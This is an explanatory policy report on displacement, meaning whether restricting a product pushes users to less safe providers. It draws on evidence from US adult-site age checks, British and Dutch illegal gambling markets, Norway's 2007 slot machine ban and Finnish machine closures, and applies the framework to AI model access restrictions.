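# Does restricting access to AI push users to less safe providers? Evidence from gambling, derivatives and AI

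## What displacement is and how it is measured

Displacement occurs when people respond to a restriction on one product by using another provider instead. For example, some players take up online casinos when a government removes slot machines, and some customers sign up with a competitor when an AI company stops serving their country. Regulators, economists and industry lobbyists have long argued over this effect, mostly in gambling, because the new provider may protect customers less well than the old one. If enough use shifts to a provider that is harmful enough, a restriction intended to reduce harm increases it.

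In online gambling, the usual alternative is an offshore provider, a company that serves a country's residents from abroad without that country's licence. In retail derivatives, regulators have capped leverage, the size of a trading position relative to the money the trader puts up. Many of these caps apply to contracts for difference (CFDs), which are leveraged bets with a broker on the change in an asset's price. A trader who wants more leverage can open an account with a broker under laxer rules. In AI, a user who loses access to one model can switch to another company's model or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters (weights) so that anyone can run it.

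### What happens to blocked use

Take one unit of use that a restriction blocks: an hour on a website, a euro lost at a casino, a thousand tokens (a token is the unit of text a model processes). The use may simply stop. It may continue at the restricted service because the user gets round the block, for instance with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place and so hides where the user is. That is circumvention. Or it may move to another provider, which is displacement. Write s, c and d for the fractions of blocked use that stop, continue by circumvention and move. The fraction d is the displacement share, and

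s + c + d = 1.

Now set the harm from one unit of ordinary use at the restricted provider to 1. The restriction takes that 1 away. Circumvented use brings back k per unit, where k is the harm of use through a workaround relative to ordinary use of the same service. Displaced use brings back r per unit, where r is the harm ratio: harm per unit of use at the alternative provider, divided by harm per unit at the restricted one. The change in harm per unit of blocked use is therefore

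−1 + c·k + d·r.

Suppose first that nobody can get around the block, so c = 0. Harm then falls only if d·r is less than 1, which means d must be below 1/r, the break-even share. If the alternative is twice as harmful as the original, the restriction raises total harm once more than half of the blocked use moves there. If it is five times as harmful, the restriction raises total harm once more than a fifth moves. If the alternative is no more harmful than the original, the break-even share is 1 or higher, so displacement cannot raise total harm.

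With circumvention, the break-even share becomes (1 − c·k)/r. When k = 1, people who circumvent the block do the same harm as before, so they drop out of the comparison. Harm then falls if, among those who either move or stop, the share who move, d/(s + d), is below 1/r. But k can exceed 1. For example, a gambler who lied about being abroad may have trouble collecting winnings, and a free VPN may come from a company that sells its users' browsing records.

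It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. The value of r should be the ratio for the people who actually move, who may be heavier or more vulnerable users than average. The formula also assumes that each hour or euro that leaves one provider becomes exactly one hour or euro at another. A player who leaves a casino with deposit limits for one without them may lose more than before, and the calculation must include that extra loss. The formula also has no term for benefits, so it can make a restriction look good even if the restriction ends a great deal of harmless and useful activity.

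### A worked case: age checks on adult websites

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) provides an unusually complete measurement of s, c and d, though it studies pornography rather than gambling or AI. It tracks what users did after US states required age checks on pornographic websites. Since 2023, 25 states have passed laws requiring these sites to verify that visitors are adults, by government identification or something comparable. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors, including adults. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, continued to operate without age checks.

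Their data come from Comscore, a measurement company whose panel members install software that logs their browsing. The sample covers 554,866 devices from January 2022 to December 2024. Comscore has a fixed home location for each device, so a visit from Texas through a VPN server in another state still counts as a Texas visit. Brown and colleagues used a stacked difference-in-differences design. For each of 15 states, they compared the change in weekly minutes on adult sites, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it, with the change over the same weeks in states that had no block yet or never got one. They then pooled the 15 comparisons. Seasonal swings and national trends cancel out because they affect both groups.

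In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was down 54%. Time on XVideos was up by about a third and on XNXX by about a fifth. Across the 25 largest adult sites, total time fell by only 10%. In round numbers, for every 100 hours before the restrictions:

| | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that never complied | 50 | 60 |
| Sites that complied | 50 | 30 |
| All 25 sites | 100 | 90 |

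The formula leaves out the half of the original time spent on sites that ignored the law, because those hours were never blocked. Of the 50 blocked hours, 30 continued, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs, 10 moved to non-complying sites and 10 stopped. That makes c = 0.6, d = 0.2 and s = 0.2. If k = 1 and the non-complying sites are twice as harmful per hour (r = 2), the change in harm is −1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0, so total harm is unchanged even though use falls. With r = 1.5, harm falls by a tenth of the harm the blocked hours used to cause, and with r = 3 it rises by a fifth. These values of r are only illustrative, since the study measured time, not harm.

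The 10 hours are 10% of all use but 20% of blocked use. The displacement share is 20%, because its denominator is blocked use.

The circumvention estimate is less certain than the other two. The panel doesn't record VPN use, so c counts all the time that remained on complying sites, including time from adults who lawfully proved their age on sites that offered a check. Pornhub, which offered no check, accounted for 59% of baseline time on complying sites (1.40 of 2.39 weekly minutes per device). That doesn't fit well with Brown and colleagues' reason for considering lawful use negligible, which is that Pornhub had the vast majority of the time. Their estimates also imply that more of the remaining time was on the other complying sites (about 0.77 minutes) than on Pornhub (0.64). In addition, they classified sites partly by checking which ones restricted access in May 2026, well after the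 data end, so the complying group could include a site that complied late. True circumvention may well be below 60%. The roughly even split between moving and stopping, which determines the sign when k = 1, depends much less on these problems.

That split is uncertain. Time on all adult sites fell by an estimated half a minute a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 minutes. Some of the time counted as stopped may have moved to Reddit or TikTok, although the increases there were imprecise and, combined with the change on Twitter/X, came to less than half of the fall. The panel excludes minors, who were the target of the laws, and private-browsing sessions. Desktop computers make up 87% of the panel, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices.

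### What each measure misses

Few restrictions come with a panel like Comscore's. More often, the best records belong to the firms that obeyed the rule. Those records overstate the fall in use because they don't show whether a customer quit or went elsewhere. Pornhub's servers locate visitors by their internet address, so they would register a drop of nearly 100% in a blocked state. Panel data for complying sites alone would show a drop of 40%, while the actual fall was 10%.

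The financial accounts of licensed gambling firms measure money well. The standard measure is gross gaming revenue, which is stakes minus prizes paid out and equals what players lose. According to *Measurement of effects on online gambling*, a report by the Dutch gambling regulator, Ksa, players in the Netherlands hold about 2.4 accounts each, and the regulator's database of operators' records does not link one person's accounts. Losses per account can therefore fall simply because people spread their play over more accounts. The regulator also tracks channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators, which can be a share of players or a share of money.

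Researchers can use surveys to reach people who stopped and people who moved, and to ask them why, but surveys are poor at measuring amounts. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025), a series of reports by the regulator for Great Britain, rules out surveys as a way to estimate illegal spending, because gamblers recall their spending badly and many do not know whether a site has a licence. Samples of people who stopped or moved are also small. When the Commission asked users of unlicensed sites what they did there, it had 117 respondents, so the share who placed bets could be anywhere from 25% to 43%.

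This problem is worse for rare behaviour. The Commission's first survey baseline for illegal-site use, published in November 2026, was 1% (Halvorsen 2026, in *UKGC*). If another 1% of respondents wrongly reported using illegal sites, the estimate would double. In December the Commission cautioned that its main survey, which estimated that 49% of adults had gambled in the past four weeks, may overestimate participation (Tupikova 2026, in *Gambling Commission GSGB*).

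Web-traffic estimates don't rely on people's memory. In an earlier part of *Illegal online gambling* (2025), the Commission searched for the phrases people use to find unlicensed casinos, removed licensed sites and sites that block British visitors, and identified about 1,000 illegal sites over 15 months. It then bought estimates of visits and visit length from Similarweb, a web-analytics company. These estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for May 2024 is 293 million minutes, with an interval from 135 to 574 million. Part of the uncertainty comes from adjusting for VPN use. In the Commission's survey, 26% of people who knowingly used unlicensed sites had a VPN on for gambling or all the time, but because of sampling error the multiplier used to adjust for this could be anywhere from 1.24 to 1.51. The estimates also exclude gambling inside apps or on messaging services such as Telegram.

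Converting minutes on illegal sites into money adds more guesswork. On licensed sites in 2018–19, online casino play cost players an average of £1.12 a minute and bingo £0.07, so the total depends heavily on what people do on illegal sites. The 117 respondents' answers were meant to show this, but the Commission has no per-minute figure for sports betting, their most common activity.

Search volume data is cheap, quick to obtain and available for almost any country. *Do Age Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google data on the same US laws and found 51% fewer searches for the largest complying site after three months. That is close to the 54% fall in time on Pornhub in the Comscore panel, so search volume was a good measure of what happened to that one site. It cannot be used to calculate the 10% figure, because Google publishes only relative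 search interest, which does not add up across sites. Google also locates users by internet address, so people using a VPN drop out of the data for the state being studied. Search data also misses regular users who type in a site's address from memory.

The newest data come from bank records. In October 2026 the Commission released a study of people who had agreed to share their account data. *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the study counted 3,426 payments to illegal operators. According to *UKGC Study* (2026), 91% of those who paid illegal operators repeatedly also used licensed ones, and 45% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the range that marks problem gambling. Because most of these people had not left the licensed market, the number of people using illegal sites is a poor measure of how much money moved.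 They were also far from average gamblers, so r in the formula should be estimated separately for them. However, people who consent to share their bank statements may differ from those who do not, and a stake in cryptocurrency may not appear as a payment to a casino.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is token counts, such as those from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to many companies' models. These counts leave out anyone who uses a provider directly or runs a model on their own machine.

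### Why a large offshore share is weak evidence

A large offshore share, even if measured accurately, does not show that a restriction caused it. In the adult-website case, non-complying sites had two-thirds of the remaining time after the laws took effect (60 of 90 hours), but they already had 50 of those hours beforehand, and only 10 had moved.

The Gambling Commission observes that gambling, too, has always had an illegal market. Some of its customers are under age and could never have lawfully used a licensed firm. Others have signed up to GamStop, a scheme through which people bar themselves from all licensed online gambling in Great Britain. SoloAzar's *The UK Gambling Commission concludes four-part series on illegal online gambling* (2025) points out that their gambling is not simply revenue that licensed firms have lost. Self-exclusion is also a restriction, so gambling that gets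 past it is displacement in the full sense, but it is weak evidence of the effect of a new tax or a stake limit.

*Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that, in the Commission's own interviews and surveys, key reasons for using illegal sites included looking for sites outside GamStop and wariness of data checks. This is evidence that rules displace some users, but estimating d requires data on use before and after the restriction, at both the old and the new providers, and a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the restriction.

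### Who estimates illegal markets

Regulators, academics, associations of licensed operators and market-data firms all publish estimates of illegal gambling, and their estimates for Britain differ widely. Racing Post's *Illegal bookmakers now control nine per cent of UK market* compares an estimate from the data vendor Yield Sec that 9% of the online market is illegal with an estimate of 5.3% from the analysts Regulus. In a market of about £8.2 billion a year, the difference is about £300 million.

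Estimates of stakes differ more. H2 Gambling Capital, another data firm, put offshore betting at £16.6 billion in 2025 and roughly £5 billion in 2019, according to The Straight's *Report says UK illegal gambling market has surged since 2019*. In 2024 the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that gamblers staked £2.7 billion on illegal sites, plus up to £1.6 billion in underground venues. Frontier did this work for the operators' association, the Betting and Gaming Council, and PoliticsHome carried it as partner content. Frontier's online figure is about half of H2's figure for 2019.

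Some estimates appear to conflict only because one counts stakes and the other counts losses. Players bet their winnings again, so total stakes are much larger than total losses. If operators kept 5% of stakes, for example, H2's £16.6 billion in stakes would leave them £830 million. Yield Sec's figure of £379 million in losses for the first half of 2025 is not far from that, since it would come to about £760 million over a full year at the same rate.

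The disagreement over whether illegal gambling is growing is harder to explain. Yield Sec's press release, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue* (2025), puts illegal revenue at £583 million for all of 2024, so the first half of 2025 was 30% above the previous year's average half. By the Commission's estimates, time spent on illegal sites in that half-year was about 8% lower than in the half-year before. Livesley (2026), in *Illegal gambling*, extended the Commission's series to February 2026 and still found no sustained growth. Both could be right if players lost more per minute, or if traffic shifted to places that Similarweb does not track. The second explanation is plausible because VPN use in Britain jumped in July 2025, when age checks under the Online Safety Act began, and settled about 40% above its earlier level,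 according to figures from the communications regulator Ofcom.

Every producer of these estimates has an interest in the result. Licensed operators lose customers to illegal sites and also bear the cost of tighter rules, and their association used the Frontier figures to argue for "balanced regulations". A firm that sells monitoring benefits from having more to monitor, while growth in the illegal market would reflect badly on the regulator. The producers differ in how much of their method readers can check. In November 2025 the Gambling Commission declined to publish an estimate of the market's size because an error of half a percentage point in the illegal share would shift the result by £34.5 million. It also urged caution with outside figures that come without a method or a margin of error. Its time series is therefore the better guide to the trend, though it does not show how much is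 spent illegally. A year later the Commission published a survey baseline, and *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline* (Tupikova, 2026) reported a comment from an organisation called GCI that prevalence is not revenue. The comment is correct, and it is also a mistake to quote a share of revenue as if it were a share of people.

### Three ways to restrict AI

Restrictions on AI differ in what they block, and so in what counts as stopping, circumventing and moving.

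A restriction on weights keeps a model's parameters from the public, because the developer chooses not to release them or a government forbids it. It can prevent new copies but cannot recall those people have already downloaded, and developers receive no usage records from models run on private machines. The obvious alternative for blocked users is another developer's open-weight model.

Other restrictions cut off access to a model that stays on its provider's servers. Users reach such a model through an app or an API, the interface that software uses to call it. The restriction can apply to one country, as with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, or to everyone, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The provider can measure exactly how much use it lost but, like a licensed casino, can't see where its customers went. Users can get around a national block with VPNs or resellers.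 If the model is unavailable to everyone, circumvention is impossible, so c is zero and the simple break-even share applies.

A capability tier leaves the service open but reserves a certain model or function for some users, such as those who have verified their identity, so it may block only a single request. A user who borrows a verified account is circumventing the tier, and one who takes the request to another company has moved. A user who settles for the same company's weaker model has stopped using the blocked capability.

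Gambling and trading losses fall mainly on the customer, but an AI model can also help its user harm other people. The few users who want that may be the most determined to find another provider. If they switch while nearly everyone else stops, the displacement share can be low across all tokens but high for the use the restriction was meant to prevent.

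## Norway's removal of slot machines, 2006 to 2009

In 2001 more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations. By 2005 the machines accounted for 45% of the country's gross gaming revenue, according to *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021), a study by researchers at the University of Bergen and the Norwegian gambling regulator.

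The government wanted to give the state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on slot machines to reduce addiction, enforce the age limit and prevent fraud. The private companies sued. While the case was in the courts, the government banned banknote payments in the machines and change machines on the premises, starting on 1 July 2006. The state won its case in spring 2007, and all the machines had to be removed on 1 July 2007.

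For about a year and a half nothing replaced the slot machines, although bingo halls kept machines of their own. Norsk Tipping tested replacements in two counties in autumn 2008 and introduced them more widely from 2009, with about one new machine for every five old ones. Players need a personal card, which enforces a maximum loss and lets them set lower limits or bar themselves from playing. The public health researcher Ingeborg Rossow told Wikström (2017), in *Increased accessibility leads to greater harm*, that the new machines pay out no cash and have less of the usual light and sound.

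### Where the money went

The research institute SINTEF followed up the ban for the regulator. SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban* includes the regulator's figures for total stakes, here in billions of kroner:

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines (2009: the new ones) | 27.8 | 23.2 | 10.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Bingo | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
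| Other licensed games | 12.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Total | 42.4 | 38.2 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 21.6 |

The banknote ban covered only the second half of 2006. If machine stakes stayed at the 2005 rate in the first half, they fell by about a third in the second, when the only change was that players needed coins. Stakes on other games rose by 0.4 billion kroner that year, less than a tenth of the fall in machine stakes.

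Between 2005 and 2008, slot machine stakes fell by 27.8 billion and stakes on other licensed games rose by 4.4 billion, or 16% of that fall. About half of the increase was in bingo.

Losses are a better measure of harm than stakes. Gross gaming revenue, the amount players lose, fell by a third, from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines made up 45% of the 2005 figure, so their removal eliminated about 5.3 billion kroner of losses. Losses on all other gambling rose by about 1.5 billion, offsetting 28% of that drop. This share is higher for losses than for stakes because a lottery keeps much more of each krone staked than a slot machine does.

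Some of the growth in other games would probably have happened without the ban, so 28% is likely too high an estimate of the share that moved to licensed games. It can't be far too high, because stakes on those games had grown by only 0.8 billion in the four years before 2005. The lack of data on foreign websites is a larger problem. The stakes series excludes them, and the revenue series probably does too, so the 28% doesn't include any money that moved abroad.

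### What players did

The surveys that Engebø and colleagues analysed do cover foreign websites, though they count people and not money. Twice a year from 2005 to 2018, interviewers phoned about 1,000 people aged 15 or older and asked what they had played in the past 12 months. Engebø and colleagues pooled the answers of 28,251 respondents and estimated participation in three periods:

| Played in the past year | 2005–07 | 2008–13 | 2014–18 |
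|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Machine play fell by 17 percentage points after the first period. Bingo and gambling on foreign websites each rose by 0.6 points, with the increase in bingo mainly among women. The ban may not have caused the small rise on foreign websites, because participation there was already climbing between 2005 and 2007, and the difference between the first two periods is statistically significant in only some of the models.

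The fall in overall gambling is also hard to attribute to the ban. More than nine in ten machine players played other games too, so they would still have counted as gamblers after the machines were removed. Participation also fell in Sweden and Denmark, and the study has no control group. Response rates were low, with only about one in ten of the people selected taking part in June 2010.

A panel that follows the same people avoids some of these problems. Lund (2009), in *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers*, surveyed 1,293 adults who had played the machines, a couple of months before the removal and again about four months after it. After the removal, they gambled less often, fewer of them gambled at all, and fewer had gambling problems. Participation also fell among the most active players and among those at risk of a gambling problem. Play on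 other games fell too, whereas substitution would have increased it. Lund's explanation is that one kind of gambling encourages another. However, players might take longer than four months to discover internet casinos.

Lund also found no sign of an illegal market in machines, so circumvention was close to zero and the simple break-even rule applies. With a displacement share of 28%, the ban would have raised total harm only if a krone lost on the substitutes did more than 3.6 times as much harm as a krone lost on the machines.

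Teenagers gambled less after the banknote ban, even before the machines were removed. *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines* (Hansen and Rossow, 2010) used surveys of about 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in each of the years 2004, 2005 and 2006. After the ban, pupils played slot machines 20% less often, and the share who played them frequently fell by 26%. Overall gambling fell by 10%, so pupils had not simply switched to other games, and the share with gambling problems fell by 20%. An earlier trend is unlikely to explain these falls, because nothing changed significantly between 2004 and 2005.

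Hansen's thesis *Game over?* adds a survey from 2008, after the full removal. Gambling among pupils fell after both steps, but problem gambling did not follow the same pattern. Hansen concluded that other changes in the gambling market may have contributed to the trends.

### Problem gamblers

Calls to the national helpline for problem gamblers fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a drop of nearly 70%. But SINTEF's population surveys found no significant change in the share of people with a gambling problem, which was 0.7% in early 2007, before the removal, and 0.8% about a year after it.

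These results conflict less than they seem to. Each SINTEF survey had about 3,450 respondents, so each percentage represents roughly 25 people. SINTEF calculated that only a halving or doubling of the share would be statistically significant. In the 2007 data, Bakken, Gøtestam and colleagues (2009) found that 34.6% of problem gamblers named slot machines as their most important game, while 26.9% already named internet gambling. If all the slot machine players had recovered and nobody else had changed, prevalence would have fallen from 0.7% to just under 0.5%, which might not have been a significant change. Rossow (2018), in *The total consumption model applied to gambling*, notes that surveys of problem gambling share this weakness with surveys of other rare behaviour.

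The helpline figure includes only people who know about the helpline and decide to call. SINTEF interviewed several problem gamblers who had never heard of it.

The most worrying evidence comes from a clinic in Bergen. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (Bu and Skutle, 2013) examined 99 patients who sought treatment there for gambling addiction between October 2006 and October 2009. After the ban, patients most often gambled on the internet or on a sports-betting game called Odds. Their problems were also more severe, with more debt, heavier drinking, and more suicidal thoughts and attempts.

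Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports that machine players fell from a majority of those seeking treatment to a third. Their share could fall this much without anyone switching to other games. If a clinic has 60 machine players and 40 other patients, and 40 of the machine players recover, machine players make up a third of those who remain. If the milder cases recovered, the remaining patients would also have more severe problems on average.

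That can't be the whole explanation, because the clinic had few patients just after the ban and then filled up again. But the later patients seem to have been largely different people. Skutle described the typical machine player as elderly and single, while the later patients were younger and more often married, employed and highly educated. Online gambling was growing anyway, and some of these patients might have come to the clinic even if the shops had kept their slot machines.

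Still, some machine players did move to other gambling. SINTEF talked to 29 people with a current or past gambling problem who had responded to its newspaper advertisements. Seventeen were still playing the machines when the ban came. Nine of these stopped or cut down sharply because of it, and one said it had saved his life. The other eight gambled as much as before or more, mostly on internet slot machines and the machines in bingo halls. One of them now played online at night and lost more than he used to.

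The seventeen volunteers' answers suggest that displacement was much higher among people with gambling problems than among machine players in general, though the volunteers are not a representative sample. If eight in seventeen were displaced, the break-even harm ratio falls from 3.6 to about 2, which is plausible for someone who switches from a coin-fed machine to an internet casino with a credit card. The ban probably reduced harm overall, given how much less Norwegians lost and how few called the helpline, but it left some of the worst-affected gamblers worse off.

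### A closure with a control group

Norway removed its machines everywhere at once, so there is no region without the ban to compare against. Finland came closer to an experiment. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Finnish competition authority, uses records from Veikkaus, the state gambling monopoly, to compare two neighbouring hospital districts during the second wave of COVID-19. From November 2020 to May 2021, North Savo was the only district in the country that kept its slot machines open throughout. In Central Finland they were off for almost the whole period. People's movements in the two districts, as measured by Google, were similar.

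Total stakes in Central Finland fell by 36% relative to North Savo, which Buri and colleagues round to about 40%, or by 50 to 60 euros a month per adult. Stakes on other games in physical outlets rose by 6%. Online stakes fell by an estimated 1%, with a margin of error that includes an increase of up to about 2.5%. When the machines came back on, play soon returned to the level of North Savo, and the closure had no measurable effect over the following year.

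Veikkaus's records exclude foreign websites, which account for about half of online gambling in Finland. The Norwegian evidence has the same gap. Buri and colleagues found no difference between the districts in Google searches for online casinos or for two rival operators, so a mass move to foreign sites is unlikely. But a small number of heavy players who already had foreign accounts could have moved a good deal of money without searching.

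The same paper shows that removing only some of the machines has much less effect than removing them all. In 2022 and 2023, 486 Finnish shops, bars and other outlets lost their machines while others nearby kept theirs. Buri and colleagues compared 14,830 players who had used the closed outlets with 324,439 who had not. About two-thirds of the play at the closed outlets moved to other machines, and total stakes fell by only 6%. Veikkaus owns all the machines, so these players did not change provider, but their behaviour shows how readily people move to a nearly identical substitute close by. The review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that gambling revenue rose in South Australia, which limited the number of machines per venue.

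Heavy players again behaved differently from the rest. After a closure, the fifth of players with the highest machine stakes spent 8% more on other Veikkaus games, though their total stakes still fell by 6%. Spending on those games did not change significantly in the other groups.

### Use created by convenience

The simplest explanation for the low displacement in both countries is that much of the play happened only because the machines were there. A person who buys milk and puts the change into a slot machine may not want to gamble enough to look for another way to do it. In SINTEF's 2009 questionnaire, 80% of the former machine players had played less than once a month, and 88% of these said the removal made no difference to their gambling. The effect of the banknote ban fits this explanation, since the ban was only a minor nuisance to anyone determined to play. The quick return of play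 in Finland fits too, because if the closure had changed people's wish to gamble, the effect should have lasted after the closure ended.

Convenience matters for addicted players too, but more as a source of temptation. Several of SINTEF's interviewees were relieved that they could enter a shop without being tempted to play. One gambler's relative could once again send him out with a 200-krone note and see him come back with milk and bread. Among the 35 respondents who had played at least weekly, 57% were glad the machines were gone and 20% were unhappy.

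Two other conditions helped. Slot machines are large and earn money only where people can see them, so the authorities could find and remove nearly all of them. Online substitutes were also weak in 2007. Most people would have had to sit down at a computer, find a foreign site and send it money, and fewer than one in twenty Norwegians had done so in the past year. Mobile gambling became common much later. The share of Norwegian gamblers who played on a phone rose from 17% in 2015 to 49% in 2019. Restrictions on online gambling, such as the Dutch deposit limits of 2024 or India's ban on real-money games in 2025, lack these advantages because users can easily reach a substitute online.

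### Foreign websites since the ban

The share of Norwegians gambling on foreign sites changed little in the decade after the ban, from 4.2% in 2008–13 to 4.5% in 2014–18, even though online gambling grew quickly across Europe and foreign operators spent much more on television advertising aimed at Norwegians.

Norwegian policy changed twice in those years. In June 2010 the government prohibited banks from handling payments to gambling companies without a Norwegian licence. In 2014 Norsk Tipping launched its own online casino, bingo and scratch games, with compulsory loss limits. The share of Norwegians who played such games with any provider rose from 1.6% to 5.6% between the two periods, while participation on foreign sites barely changed. Engebø and colleagues think the new games and the restrictions on foreign operators together prevented growth in gambling on foreign sites. That is plausible,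 but their surveys cannot separate the effects of the two policies, and spending per player on foreign sites could have risen even though participation was stable.

The government tightened the payment ban in 2019 and in 2021 extended its advertising ban to companies that carry gambling advertisements broadcast from abroad, but it did not yet block the foreign sites themselves. In 2023, Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising* reported that the number of Norwegians with a gambling addiction had halved in four years to 23,000, and that the number at risk had fallen from 122,000 to 93,000. Ståle Pallesen, a co-author of both the new research and the study with Engebø, suggested that less advertising and stricter payment controls had contributed. He also named the debt register that Norway introduced in 2019, which is not directly connected with foreign websites.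 Nobody has yet worked out how much of the fall each measure explains.

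## The Dutch limits on gambling deposits since October 2024

The Dutch deposit limits restrict people who pay hundreds of euros a month into online casinos and betting sites, whereas Norway's slot machine ban mostly affected casual players.

The Netherlands began licensing online gambling operators in October 2021 and tightened its rules on deposits on 1 October 2024. According to the Ksa's evaluation, players who want to set their limit on gross deposits (all the money they pay in) above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24, must first contact the operator. The Ksa also expects operators to block further deposits for the rest of the calendar month once a player's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) pass €700, or €300 for players under 24, unless the operator can show that the player can afford the losses.

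Each operator applies the limit separately. Ksa's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), the regulator's half-yearly monitor, reports that 27 licensed operators were active in December 2025. An adult could therefore in principle deposit €700 with each, or €18,900 a month in total, before anyone checked their finances.

### Losses on licensed sites

Operators did enforce the limits. Before October 2024, 9.7% of players made net deposits above the new thresholds. The share fell to 3.8% in October and to 2.2% in March 2025, after the Ksa had called operators to account over their affordability checks. The Ksa compared the period before the rules with the months up to May 2025:

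| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per account per month | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing over €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of licensed revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Monthly searches for the top 100 illegal sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

Licensed revenue in May 2025 was 16% below its level in September 2024, while searches for illegal sites rose by 23%. The share of accounts with losses under €100 barely changed, so the rules mainly affected the players with heavy losses they targeted.

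Some of the heavy losses stayed on licensed sites. Accounts losing over €1,000 contributed about €86 of the €116 average before the rules and about €17 of the €81 average afterwards, a fall of €69. The contribution of all other accounts rose from about €30 to €64, so roughly half of the money that left the top bracket reappeared in lower ones. Presumably some heavy players kept using the same account and lost less, while others spread their losses over several accounts.

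Opening a second licensed account to deposit another €700 circumvents the limit, if the licensed market as a whole counts as the restricted service. The Ksa saw no sign of this at first. But in the second half of 2025, players used an average of 1.38 million accounts a month, up from 1.29 million in the half-year before, while the estimated number of monthly players fell from 540,000 to 500,000. The Ksa suspects that some players are avoiding the limits. They would have to be a minority, since 60% of players visited only one licensed operator in those six months and 21% visited four or more. *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that accounts rose again in early 2026 while player numbers held steady.

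This makes the fall in losses look larger per account than it was per player. The average loss per account fell 37%, from €116 before the rules to €73 in the second half of 2025. The average loss per player on licensed sites fell only 23%, from €160 a month in the first half of 2024 to €124 in the second half of 2025. That was 6% higher than in the first half of 2025.

### Most of the players, about half of the money

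In the first quarter of 2025, 93% of online players used only licensed sites and another 3% used both licensed and unlicensed sites. The Ksa takes these figures from a browsing panel like Comscore's, run by the research company GfK. Licensed sites took a far smaller share of the money, which the Ksa estimates at 49% to 59% for 2025.

Both figures can be right if a few people lose most of the money. Suppose that 95 out of 100 players lose €100 a month each on licensed sites, and the other five lose €1,900 each on illegal ones. Each group loses €9,500, so licensed operators have 95% of the players and 50% of the money. If one of the five returned to a licensed site, their share of the players would rise by one percentage point and their share of the money by ten.

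The actual figures for the second half of 2025 look similar. In an average month, 480,000 people played only on licensed sites, 20,000 on both kinds and 30,000 only on illegal ones. Licensed operators took in €100 million a month. The Ksa put their share of the money at 53%, which implies about €89 million a month for illegal sites. The 50,000 people who used illegal sites would have lost an average of nearly €1,800 a month there, nine times the €200 that the average customer of licensed sites lost.

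Losses this uneven are not unusual in gambling. Before the limits, the 3.9% of licensed accounts in the top bracket lost an average of about €2,200 a month. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), the junior minister responsible for gambling, cited survey results in which more than a third of people on illegal sites met the criteria for high-risk gambling, compared with 9% of all online players.

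The exact ratio is much less certain. GfK's panel contains only about 300 online players, so the estimate of 50,000 people on illegal sites rests on fewer than 30 panel members. With sampling error alone, the average loss could be anywhere from about €1,300 to €2,700 a month. Heavy gamblers who use illegal sites may also be unwilling to install tracking software. If so, there are more of them than estimated, and they lose less on average than estimated.

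A panel this small cannot detect if one player in a hundred moves, even though that could shift a tenth of the money, so a stable player share is poor evidence that few heavy users have left. VNLOK, the association of licensed online operators, makes this criticism in SBC News' *KSA views ‘structural shift’ as Dutch online gambling revenue falls sharply*, calling the player share a "false metric", and warns that high-value players are increasingly moving to unlicensed operators. Testing that warning requires measuring where the money goes over time.

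### Revisions to the money series

The Ksa estimates the revenue of illegal gambling sites from how often people in the Netherlands google them, which misses anyone who types in the address directly. It adopted this method only when it first evaluated the new rules, and has since revised the results substantially.

The largest known problem with the search data is that the Ksa suspects three illegal operators of inflating their own search volumes. Searches for them swung so much in 2024 and 2025 that, if searches tracked the size of the illegal market, it would have quadrupled within a few months and then halved. Searches for other operators showed no similar swings, and the Ksa found no advertising campaign, sports event or rule change that could explain them. It removed the three operators from the data in spring 2026. The 23% rise in searches was calculated before this correction, so part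 of it may be artificial.

The table shows how the estimates have changed. The last column is calculated from the licensed share and licensed revenue.

| Estimate | Period | Licensed share of money | Implied illegal losses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | Early 2025 | 49% | €104 million |
| Spring 2026 | First half of 2025 | 56% | €79 million |
| Spring 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 53% | €89 million |
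| October 2026 | 2024 | 54% | €105 million |
| October 2026 | 2025 | 59% | €70 million |

The October figures come from *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026). The calculation assumes that they refer to online gambling, as the Ksa's earlier figures do. In spring the Ksa described a long, slow decline in the licensed share, but according to the October figures the share rose by five percentage points in the first full year of the limits.

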